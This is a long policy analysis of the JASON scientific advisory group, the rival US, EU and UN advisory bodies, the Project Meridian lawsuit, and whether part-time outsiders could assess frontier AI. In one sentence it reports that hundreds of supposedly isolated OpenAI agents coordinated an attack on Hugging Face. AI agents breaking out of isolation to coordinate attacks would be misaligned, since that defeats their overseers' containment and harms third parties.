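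The Pentagon took more than a year to comply. In January 2020 the NNSA extended its contract by up to a year so that JASON could finish its studies. The NNSA spent $12 million on the contract, which ran to March 30, 2021, according to Federal Compass' *CONTRACT AWARD TO MITRE CORPORATION FOR PROGRAM MANAGEMENT AND LOGISTIC SUPPORT*. The Pentagon requested no money for JASON for fiscal year 2021, so the House added it. HigherGov's *JASON Recompete* (2020) shows that the Pentagon invited bids on December 23, 2020, a year after the act became law.

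The Pentagon announced the award to MITRE, the only bidder, in March 2021, as the NNSA's contract was about to end. According to the announcement, reprinted by Defense Daily, the contract was worth at most $46,980,753 and would serve the acquisition office. Congress had restored the old arrangement, but JASON lasted until then only because the NNSA wanted its studies enough to pay the running costs for nearly two years.

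### The search for a new manager in 2026

Agencies used almost all of the 2021 contract. HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010*, last updated in March 2026, lists $52.3 million in orders, of which the government had committed $46.0 million. The newest, described in HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026), was a one-year management order worth up to $7.0 million, which took the total past the contract's original limit. On March 10 the Pentagon gave notice that it needed to raise that limit, according to GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026).

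These records give a rough idea of demand for JASON's work, which seems to have held fairly steady after the crisis. Excluding the two management orders, they include about $14.6 million for studies over five years, or just under $3 million a year. Agencies had ordered about $2.5 million of studies in 2021 and $3 million in the first seven months of 2022.

The Pentagon extended the period for placing orders from March 31 to August 27, 2026. On May 21 it published a notice asking which organizations might want to manage JASON after that. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* describes a group of about 70 scholars, more than most earlier counts, though those counts may have left out senior advisers. The manager would have to host at least four meetings a year. According to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026), it would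 also handle clearances for some of the government's most restricted programs and run a secure facility.

Citing the need for unbiased research, the Pentagon intended to consider only two kinds of organization to manage JASON: university research centers affiliated with the Defense Department, and federally funded research centers, which private organizations run for the government. The restriction makes sense, since a company that sells weapons should not manage the group that judges them. It also leaves few possible replacements for MITRE, which earns nearly all of its money from running federally funded centers.

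It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since awarded a new contract. The May notice was only an inquiry, which an agency makes before it invites bids. The latest management order runs until February 28, 2027, so MITRE can continue to support studies that agencies ordered by August 27. But unless the Pentagon has signed a new contract or extended the old one again, agencies no longer have a master contract under which to order new studies.

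### Cuts to other science committees

JASON's contract came up for renewal while the government was getting rid of many of its other outside advisers. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the government has dismissed hundreds of volunteer experts since President Trump returned to office in January 2025. In an executive order that February, Trump ended several advisory committees, including one on long COVID, and said a smaller government would reduce waste. The Pentagon later merged its innovation board with another advisory board.

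In 2025 the Department of Energy made one of the largest changes, replacing the six committees that advised its Office of Science, each on a different field, with a single committee. *DOE Science Committee Draws Concerns Over Limited Expertise* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the new committee has 22 members and that the subcommittees writing its reports have six to eight each. Only eight of the 22 had served on the earlier committees, and none of them on the nuclear science committee. Former members doubt that the new committee knows enough to write rigorous long-range plans.

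The complaint is partly justified, because with six to eight people on each subcommittee, the department has far fewer specialists to draw on when it plans expensive facilities that take years to build. But former members have an interest in defending the committees they served on, and a scientist can be an expert without having sat on one. A panel of particle physicists is also unlikely to recommend spending less on particle physics, so a single committee might find it easier to compare the needs of different fields.

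Some boards have continued to recruit. *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Department of the Air Force appointed 14 members to its Scientific Advisory Board in July 2026. The air force chooses that board's members, so it can change the board's outlook without closing it. The Pentagon cannot change JASON's outlook this way, but it can still stop paying for JASON. In March 2026 it instead ordered another year of management and moved to raise the contract's limit. It had reason to do so because of the 2019 law and other agencies' continued demand for studies.

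## Which part-time arrangements bring AI experts into government now?

JASON can meet in private and choose its own members partly because it works through a contractor. Agencies that want part-time help from AI experts usually set up an advisory committee instead, or hire the experts as temporary employees. The armed forces can also make them reserve officers.

### Advisory committees

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972, shortly before Nixon ended PSAC. It covers groups that the president or an agency "established or utilized" to get advice and that include people from outside the government. According to CREW, Public Citizen and POGO's *Complaint* (2026), such a committee must have a charter, a defined purpose and a fairly balanced membership, and must open its meetings and records to the public. Balance depends on both the members' points of view and the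 committee's work, so a technical panel does not need equal numbers from every side of a political argument.

The act lets an agency close a meeting to discuss classified information or trade secrets, but the agency must give its reasons in writing. The act also exempts the Central Intelligence Agency's committees and any group made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees.

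The courts have also exempted some groups that work for contractors. In *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990), a private scientific federation had assembled an expert panel under contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and a trade publisher wanted to attend the panel's meetings. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FACA did not apply, because the federation set up the panel and the agency did not control it. JASON's position is similar, since MITRE holds the contract and JASON's own management picks the members.

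### Temporary employees and reserve officers

Most outside members of advisory committees are special government employees. An agency can hire them, with or without pay, for up to 130 days in any 365-day period. That is about half a working year, which leaves ample room for a summer session like JASON's, which lasts six weeks. The limit matters more for someone running a longer project. Elon Musk led the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency, as a special government employee. He left at the end of May 2025, about 130 days after he started.

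Federal law makes it a crime for government employees to work on a matter that would affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. But special government employees on FACA committees may advise on a question that affects their own industry as a whole, unless it would affect their employer differently from others in the industry. An official can also waive the ban after deciding that the government's need for the person outweighs the conflict.

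The looser rule is poorly suited to researchers at AI companies. It covers a member's interest in keeping a job but not stock in the employer, and AI companies pay many of their researchers partly in stock. Only a few companies build frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, so advice about those models could easily affect one company more than the others. To appoint a researcher from one of these companies, an agency would often have to grant a waiver or ask the person to sell the stock. University scientists are easier to appoint, although some of them also consult for the companies or own shares.

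The armed forces can give a civilian specialist an officer's rank directly, as they have long done with doctors and lawyers. In June 2025 the Army used this power to create Detachment 201, a unit of technology executives in the Army Reserve. Its first four members, who became lieutenant colonels, were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who had led research at OpenAI. The Army expected each to work about 120 hours a year, or fifteen eight-hour days, which is half the time JASON members work in a summer.

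Because the four serve as officers and not as a committee, the Army does not have to open their meetings to the public or balance their views. Officers belong to a chain of command. They can tell a general privately that a program will not work, but an officer would have found it very difficult to campaign publicly against the supersonic transport, as Garwin did. The arrangement is better suited to helping the Army adopt commercial technology than to giving it independent criticism.

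### The Pentagon's new science board

In early 2026 the Pentagon merged two advisory committees, the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board. The science board dated from 1956 and had held its own summer studies. The new Science, Technology and Innovation Board has up to 40 members. The *Science, Technology and Innovation Board Charter*, filed on February 25, 2026, does not mention AI, but it gives the board a permanent subcommittee on "emerging and disruptive technologies", which would include AI.

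The department controls the board much more closely than any sponsor has controlled JASON. The board works only on written tasks from the secretary, the deputy secretary or the under secretary for research and engineering. The under secretary asks the board's staff and senior officials to suggest members. A department official narrows the list, and the under secretary reviews it with the secretary's liaison to the White House. The secretary or deputy secretary appoints the members after a legal check.

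Board members serve terms of one to four years, which the department must renew annually. They need special approval to serve more than two terms in a row, so eight years is the usual maximum. Jasons often stay much longer. The turnover should help the board recruit from a field that changes as fast as AI, which JASON has found hard to do. But the annual renewals also let officials quietly drop a critic.

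Under FACA, a government officer calls or approves every committee meeting, sets the agenda and stays until the end. The officer can adjourn a meeting if he or she decides that the public interest requires it. The law includes this role to stop outsiders with private interests from taking over a committee. It protects the public from industry lobbying, but not from an agency that does not want to hear bad news.

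Subcommittees of up to 15 members do much of the detailed work. They must bring their findings to the full board, normally at a public meeting, and subcommittees and their members may not report directly to a federal official. A subcommittee member who took a case straight to a civilian official, as Lloyd Berkner did with Arctic radar in 1952, would break the charter.

The board expects to meet four times a year, and its outside members receive travel expenses but, unlike Jasons, no pay. The lack of pay will not matter to a wealthy executive, but a professor could probably earn more from almost any other summer work. The department still estimates that the board will cost $7.1 million a year, including three full-time staff, about the same as the $7.0 million ceiling on JASON's latest yearly management order.

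The board has a clear advantage over JASON for people outside the government because it is more open. Its charter is public, it must announce its meetings, and people can inspect its records unless an exemption applies, such as the one for military secrets. Readers of an unclassified JASON report usually cannot find out who belongs to the group.

### The White House, the European Union and the United Nations

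PSAC's nearest successor is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which dates from 1990. President Trump's January 2025 executive order allows it up to 24 members. The president's science adviser and his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency co-chair it, and the president appoints the other members from outside the government. PSAC ended before FACA could affect it much. The current council must follow the act, so it cannot as easily hold the private, wide-ranging discussions that Eisenhower valued.

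The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to help the European Commission enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The Commission selects up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. They must be independent of every company that provides AI systems or models. This rule excludes the people who know the newest systems best, but it avoids most of the conflicts of interest that American agencies handle with waivers.

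The European panel can also send the Commission a formal alert if its experts suspect that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, which none of the American committees can do. The Commission can then require the company to provide information and can arrange an evaluation of the model, for which it may appoint experts from the panel. A Jason needs a security clearance and an assignment to see a secret program. Panel members similarly need a legal right to examine a privately owned AI model, which they can get only through the Commission.

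The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposes them and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or institution. They must disclose conflicts of interest, but people with company ties are not automatically excluded. The panel summarizes existing research in an annual report and does not tell governments what to do. It covers only civilian uses of AI and has no power to inspect models, so it is closer to an international scientific assessment than to JASON.

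| Body | Who chooses the members | Length of service | Rule on ties to companies | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, Technology and Innovation Board | The secretary or deputy secretary of defense | Four meetings a year, for terms of up to four years | Members must deliberate free from conflicts of interest | Answer written questions from the Pentagon |
| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | The president | Part-time, at the president's pleasure | Federal ethics rules, with waivers | Advise the president |
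| Detachment 201 | The Army | About 120 hours a year | Federal ethics rules; the first members came from the industry | Help the Army adopt technology |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Renewable two-year terms | No dependence on any AI provider | Advise on enforcement and warn of risks |
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | Three years | Members disclose conflicts | Publish an annual report |

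### The lawsuit over Project Meridian

A case now before a federal court in Washington may decide how easily the Pentagon can avoid FACA. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a study of which weapons and technologies the military will need, and announced that it would be led by Musk, former House speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril. *Project Meridian* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the study's range as "from subterranean depths to the cislunar frontier", where "cislunar" refers to the space between the Earth and the Moon.

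Project Meridian resembles an early summer study. It is a temporary group with a very broad military question and 120 days to answer it, somewhat longer than Zacharias's groups usually took. According to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026), the Pentagon says a research center run by MITRE, which is also JASON's contractor, will manage the project and write the final report, due on January 28, 2027.

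Most of those who joined the early summer studies were professors, but 19 of Meridian's 21 members work in the private sector, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026). They include the executive vice chair of Oracle's board and the chief executive of Axon. Elon Musk's company SpaceX has received more than $8 billion in defense contracts in 2026, and Palmer Luckey's company has secured about $25 billion. *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026) points out that both companies could benefit from what the study recommends about autonomous weapons.

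Three watchdog groups sued on November 2: Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), Public Citizen and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). They argue that Meridian is a federal advisory committee because the Pentagon's leaders created it, direct it and filled it with outsiders. They say the Pentagon did not publish a charter or announce the project in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. By the time they sued, Meridian had met at least twice in private, and the Pentagon had given no written reason for excluding the public.

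The plaintiffs also object to the choice of members. They say nobody on the panel is likely to stress the costs and dangers of relying on AI in war, and that Hegseth's memo contains no rules on conflicts of interest. POGO had asked for a seat and received no reply.

The plaintiffs have interests of their own. Public Citizen campaigns on AI weapons and military spending, and POGO wanted to join the panel before suing to stop it. CREW's president also overstated the law when he said, in POGO's *New Lawsuit Challenges Hegseth’s Illegal ‘Future of Warfare’ Committee*, that the department is "legally barred from getting advice in secret, by defense contractors". FACA allows contractors to serve on a committee and allows the committee to discuss secrets in private. But the Pentagon must first balance the membership and explain why a meeting has to be closed, and the plaintiffs say it did neither.

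The Pentagon had not publicly responded to the suit by November 3, according to the Dispute Index. Before the groups sued, a spokesperson told NPR that MITRE was responsible for the analysis and recommendations and that it applied safeguards against conflicts of interest. The department did not say whether Musk and Luckey were special government employees or contractors. The criminal law on conflicts of interest applies to them if they are special government employees, but if they work through MITRE, the public has to rely mainly on MITRE's safeguards.

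The statement suggests that the Pentagon will defend Meridian as a contractor's study, like the food panel in 1990. Scott Amey, POGO's general counsel, told Federal News Network that the department and MITRE were presenting it as "some kind of contractor-like service", but that Hegseth had described something else in his memo. On the facts known so far, Amey has the better argument, because the defense secretary set the question and the deadline, announced the leaders and put one of his under secretaries in charge, whereas the private federation in the 1990 case had assembled its own panel. The Pentagon's best reply is that MITRE will write the report, and the outcome may depend on how free MITRE is to reject what Musk, Luckey and Gingrich want to say.

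A serious study of military AI might still have been possible under FACA. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued to open its meetings and records, as Law360's *Federal AI Panel Actions Must Be Public, EPIC Says* reports. In 2020 a judge ruled that FACA applied to the commission, which then held public meetings and still delivered its final report in March 2021. But the commission had more than two years to work, and a panel with 120 days has less time to give public notice and find a balanced set of members.

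The short deadline also makes it harder for the court to act in time. The 60 days a federal agency normally has to answer a complaint would end in early January, only a few weeks before the report is due. On November 16 the plaintiffs therefore asked the court to halt the project until it complies with FACA. According to POGO's *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders*, they also want the court to order the Pentagon to keep all the project's records and bar it from relying on the recommendations. The last request would matter most if the report came out before a ruling, although it would be hard for a judge to prevent officials from being influenced by advice they had already heard.

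A ruling against the Pentagon would not necessarily bring JASON under FACA, since JASON's own management chooses its members. But the ruling would give agencies a legal reason not to interfere with that choice. If DARPA had got its three candidates into JASON in 2001, it would have been harder to argue that the group belonged to its contractor.

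## Could a group like JASON supply frontier AI expertise to government?

JASON has already advised the Pentagon on AI. In 2016 the Pentagon's research and engineering office asked it to explain recent advances to technically minded readers with no background in computer science. The office also asked whether those advances were leading to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do any intellectual task a person can. JASON answered in an unclassified study, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), and enough time has passed to check its judgment.

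### What JASON said about AI in 2017

The Jasons wrote that the "broad and unforeseen successes" of neural networks with many layers had jolted the field of AI since about 2010. These programs learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights. The basic idea was decades old, but researchers now had big collections of labeled examples and graphics processors fast enough to train large networks on them. The Jasons sensibly advised the Pentagon to invest in the fastest-moving parts of the field and to employ people who understood them.

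They were much less impressed by AGI, where they saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution", and recommended that the Pentagon spend only modestly on it. They wrote that most computer scientists considered claims that AI threatened human existence "at best uninformed".

Five months later, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's leading models. Developers found that a large transformer trained to predict the next word of ordinary text could also translate, write programs and answer questions on almost any subject. The policy summary *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity. The Jasons had told their sponsor that progress "continues to advance in a domain specific manner", which was a fair description of 2016 but out of date within a few years.

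JASON's members had some of the evidence. They briefly explained how to train a network to predict the next word, and noted that it could then help translate a sentence or answer questions about it. This training needs no human labels, because the text supplies the right answer. Yet elsewhere they called the lack of large labeled data sets perhaps the biggest obstacle to using these networks. They also discussed a photograph of a street accordionist. No machine could then tell whether a passer-by was about to put money in his tip bag, but they thought a network might manage it if it learned from a broad enough record of human activity. They were right, but they did not consider this possibility when they advised on AGI.

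Their warnings about reliability have held up better. They wrote that engineers could not verify a network as they verify ordinary software, because nobody could know how it would respond to every possible input. Developers still have this problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other coordinated an attack that year on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The Jasons were too optimistic about self-driving cars, which they thought were held back more by policy than by technology.

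Part-time work was probably not to blame for the poor forecast. A panel of prominent AI researchers had just reached the same conclusion about AGI, and a full-time government institute would probably have agreed. The sponsor had also asked mainly about the present, and most of JASON's direct answers were correct. But the Jasons relied on a narrow set of briefers. Of the 17 they listed, nine came from universities, seven from government and one, Peter Norvig of Google, from a company. None came from OpenAI or from DeepMind, the Google laboratory whose program had beaten a Go champion that March.

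Readers could also mistake a description of the present for a prediction. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in 2017 that sentient machines "may be permanently in the realm of fiction", which was more than the Jasons had claimed. Scientists still disagree about how dangerous AI is, but the word "uninformed" is harder to defend now. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* points out that leading scientists and the executives of AI companies now give such warnings themselves.

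### Where the experts work and what they earn

When JASON began, most of the physicists it wanted were professors, but most AI researchers work for companies. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes a study that used census records to follow 42,000 AI researchers and found that the share in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019.

More recent figures are a little better for universities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, counts 442 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who took jobs in industry, universities or government in 2024. Companies hired 288, universities 145 and governments 9. Industry's share fell from 77 percent in 2022 to 65 percent in 2024 because universities hired many more people while companies hired about the same number.

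Universities could easily fill a group of 40 with capable people, but it is less clear how much those people would know about the newest models. Researchers who move permanently from universities to industry publish 65 percent fewer papers a year, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, so their former colleagues can learn less from their published work. The leading companies have also stopped reporting how large their models are, according to Stanford HAI.

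Professors of computer science still have summers without teaching. But AI academics earn a growing share of their income from second jobs, so some have probably already committed their summers to that work. Company researchers have no summer break, and their employers may not want to release them for six weeks.

JASON's reported fee of $1,200 a day is very small compared with what AI companies pay. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures cited by Fortune (2026). That is about $5,800 a day before salary, assuming 260 working days a year. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the company's staff costs at $107,000 per worker per month, or roughly $4,900 per working day. Both figures are averages for all employees, so they do not show what a typical researcher earns, and a few very large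 awards may raise them considerably.

Finkbeiner's tenfold gap between JASON and industry consulting pay was wider, but OpenAI's average employee receives these awards for a full year's work. Professors have less to lose, since the best-paid 1 percent of AI academics earned $392,000, against $1.94 million for the top 1 percent in industry, in 2015 dollars. Most professors would still find JASON's $36,000 for six weeks worth having.

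Stock also makes it harder to trust an adviser's independence. Suppose a researcher owns $5 million of shares in an AI company, and strict new safety rules would cut the value of those shares by 10 percent. Recommending the rules would cost the researcher $500,000, about 14 times the fee for the study.

### What a study needs and how long it lasts

To find out whether a new AI model would help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, somebody has to give the model the task, often many times, with expert help and a version from which the company has removed the safeguards. A theoretical physicist could show with a few pages of arithmetic that a rail gun would need too much power for a tank, but nobody can calculate in this way whether a model would help the criminal.

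The Jasons anticipated part of this problem when they found that a growing share of the most advanced research required big data sets and many processors, which only large organizations had. They urged the Pentagon to provide shared computing for academics. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that industry was producing 90 percent of notable AI models by 2024, and that universities cannot get the necessary data and computing on comparable terms. Testing a finished model takes far less computing than training one, so an advisory group would not need a company's resources, but it would still need substantial computing.

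The results also go out of date sooner. JASON reviewed how plutonium cores age in a January 2007 report, and Congress received its next assessment of the question in 2020. The 2017 AI study came out six months after its last briefing. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* estimates that AI's capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. At those rates, capabilities would grow by about 80 percent in software development and more than double in cybersecurity during a six-month gap.

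This matters most when the question is what the best model can do. But a study of how to design a fair test, or of whether a method of monitoring AI agents has a basic flaw, could remain useful for years. JASON's remarks on verification are still useful, although the networks it based them on are now obsolete.

### Who holds the secrets now

The government owned the secrets that JASON and PSAC needed, and an official could share them with a professor who had a clearance. But private companies own the most capable AI models, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes this lack of state involvement as a departure from earlier technologies. A clearance doesn't give anyone the right to examine a company's unreleased model, and according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, much of the best information about what drives AI progress "remains inside company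 walls".

A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on December 5, 2026, is an example of what this means for national security (Anthropic, 2026). The companies announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards that the government wants everyone to adopt. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings had rattled markets earlier that week.

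Private researchers briefed the government here, the reverse of the 1950s, when the government briefed outside scientists on its secrets. Neither company has said whether the National Security Agency already knew of any of the weaknesses, and the account comes from the companies themselves, which both had good reason to appear responsible. Still, the government depended on them to tell it what their models had found.

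A group like JASON could not have made these discoveries without the unreleased models, but it could have helped assess the discoveries. Mathematicians can often check an argument without the model that produced it, and this kind of work suits people who spend a few weeks reasoning together. The National Security Agency has many mathematicians, but it breaks codes as well as protecting them, so other agencies might want a second opinion on how urgent a weakness is. The companies are withholding their methods, so an outside group could give that opinion only if the companies or the government let it see the work.

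### The case for part-time outsiders

The government has secret AI programs of its own, and JASON's original advantage applies to them with little change. If an agency builds an AI system to choose targets or search intercepted messages, the officials who run it and the contractors who sell it know it best, but professors with clearances could examine it without risking their jobs. JASON has given unwelcome answers about computing before. A 2012 report concluded that a large general-purpose superconducting processor "should not be pursued", according to the Federation of American Scientists' list of JASON studies.

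Such a group could also recruit people the government cannot hire. Only nine of the new PhDs in 2024 went into government, where most salaries are capped at less than $200,000. A professor who would never leave their lab and students for a federal job might give up part of a summer. General interest is high. The Federation of American Scientists received 3,700 applications for its 2026 fellowship on AI safety policy, but probably few of the applicants were leading researchers, and many probably wanted to start a career in policy.

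A few weeks of outside work can also be valuable because the members return to their regular jobs afterward. Someone who hopes to keep a job at a government institute, or to leave it for an AI company, has a reason not to offend the institute or the companies. A tenured professor with no stake in the companies has less to fear from offending them or the institute.

### The case against, and the full-time institutes

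The main objection is that if companies decide what the group sees, they can show it their best results and leave out the failures. Eminent scientists might then endorse a safety claim they could not check. An AI company could also quote the group selectively, as the defense secretary did when he told Congress that JASON's review of Brilliant Pebbles had found no "showstoppers" but did not mention the unsolved problems. A company with a product to sell would be at least as tempted to do this.

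Another objection is that governments have already begun to hire full-time experts. Britain, which failed to establish its own JASON, announced an AI taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million. It gave the taskforce an outside advisory board from industry, universities and national security, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. The taskforce later became the UK AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. In late 2024 the two jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

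The Federation of American Scientists considers the US government's current capacity insufficient and proposes an enlarged "CAISI+" with specialist staff and its own high-security computers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly.

These institutes can do work that a summer group cannot.

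| Task | Who should do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Test new models before release | Permanent staff | Companies release models all year, and testers must keep updating their methods |
| Respond to an urgent discovery or incident | Permanent staff | Professors may be teaching when it happens |
| Run secure computers and protect company secrets | Permanent staff | The equipment needs constant attention |
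| Judge whether a safety test measures a real danger | Part-time group | The people who designed the test should not be its only judges |
| Review a secret government AI program | Part-time group | Its supporters have budgets and careers at stake |
| Check a mathematical result | Either | Agencies have mathematicians, but may want an outside opinion |

Permanent staff can also become too close to the companies, because they need the companies' cooperation to see models early. An institute that harshly criticizes a company may get the next model later or with less information. This is a good reason to have outsiders review the institute's work, but not to have them replace the institute. An outside group would depend on the same companies for access, and its members could work on the problem for only a few weeks a year.

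### Academics with guaranteed access to models

One design would keep JASON's membership and add a right of access to AI companies. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a related arrangement for research on AI security, in which universities would work with companies that share computing power and frontier models. To review a company's safety claims, a group would have to test the model without its safeguards, read the company's internal test results, including the failures, and question the staff who ran the tests.

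Some companies may voluntarily give such a group access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for independent evaluators to work inside the leading laboratories. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing to sell shares that it will accept such evaluators even if its rivals do not. That would be a useful precedent, but a company can withdraw a voluntary offer when the findings become embarrassing. Access would be guaranteed only if a law or government contract required it and set a penalty for refusing. The law or contract would also have to protect trade secrets and let the group tell officials about a serious danger without first asking the company.

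Drell's 1995 study of nuclear testing is a good model for choosing the members of an AI study. It included veterans of the weapons laboratories, and an AI study could similarly include a few former AI company researchers who had sold their shares.

A six-week study by 15 people would be cheap. Their fees would total $540,000 at JASON's reported 2019 rate. The group would also need offices, security and travel, for which the House added $3 million to JASON's budget for fiscal year 2021. For illustration, the table divides that sum among ten studies a year and assumes the group rents 500 AI processors at $3 an hour each.

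| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Members' fees | 15 people × 30 days × $1,200 | $540,000 |
| Share of running costs | $3 million ÷ 10 studies | $300,000 |
| Computing | 500 processors × 1,008 hours × $3 | $1,512,000 |
| Total | | $2,352,000 |

The computing would cost almost three times as much as the people. If the group did only one study a year, that study would have to cover all the running costs, and the total would be about $5 million. Even that is a small fraction of the $84 million proposed for CAISI. But the comparison makes the part-time group look less expensive than it would be, because the group would probably rely on an institute's computers, tests and contacts to get anything done in six weeks.

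### Company researchers under recusal rules

The government could instead invite people who build the models. They would know without weeks of briefings which tests are out of date and which claims to doubt. Under recusal rules, members step aside from any question that affects their employer.

Recusal works badly in an industry with so few companies. Suppose a group of 15 had three members from each of five AI companies. If it reviewed a model from one of them, that company's three employees would step aside, leaving 12 employees of its competitors. They would see a rival's secrets and might gain if they declared its model unsafe. If the group considered a rule for all frontier models, all 15 members would have a conflict and have to step aside. Many would also need waivers or have to sell their shares.

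Pay would be awkward too. To match OpenAI's average stock awards for 30 working days, the government would have to pay 15 people a total of about $2.6 million. If their employers kept paying them instead, the study would look cheap, but the members would be working for the companies they were supposed to judge.

Company researchers could still help with questions on which American companies' interests don't conflict, such as how a foreign model works or whether a military program is feasible. On other questions, they would be more useful as witnesses. The group could question researchers from several companies, compare their answers and write its conclusions without them. JASON heard from only one company employee in 2016, and hearing from a few more might have improved its judgment about AGI.

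### A summer study to found a laboratory

A temporary group could also decide what kind of permanent institution the government needs. Project Charles did this for air defense in 1951, and MIT then founded Lincoln Laboratory.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a similar body for AI, a laboratory for the Department of Commerce run as a federally funded research center. It would have a long-term partnership with the department and more flexibility than an agency. Such centers can generally pay more than the civil service, though probably not as much as OpenAI.

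A summer study could evaluate this proposal before Congress paid for it. Its members might spend the first weeks with CAISI, the intelligence agencies and the AI companies, finding out which questions the government cannot answer now. They could then estimate how many staff and processors it would take to answer them, and whether enlarging CAISI would be quicker. They would also need to consider whether the laboratory should belong to Commerce. Under the proposal, it would support export promotion as well as export controls, and a laboratory that helps to sell American AI abroad might be reluctant to publicize the technology's dangers.

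This design makes the best use of a short commitment because members do not have to keep up with the field afterward. It also carries the risks of the 1952 air defense study, whose organizers had settled on the Arctic radar line before they started. People who hope to run a new laboratory will tend to conclude that the country needs one. The sponsor could choose a study director who does not want to run such a laboratory and ask members at the start whether they do.

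Recruiting would be the main test, as it was for Wheeler's planned laboratory. Before recommending anything, a study for an AI laboratory should find out how many good researchers would work there for the salary the government is willing to pay.
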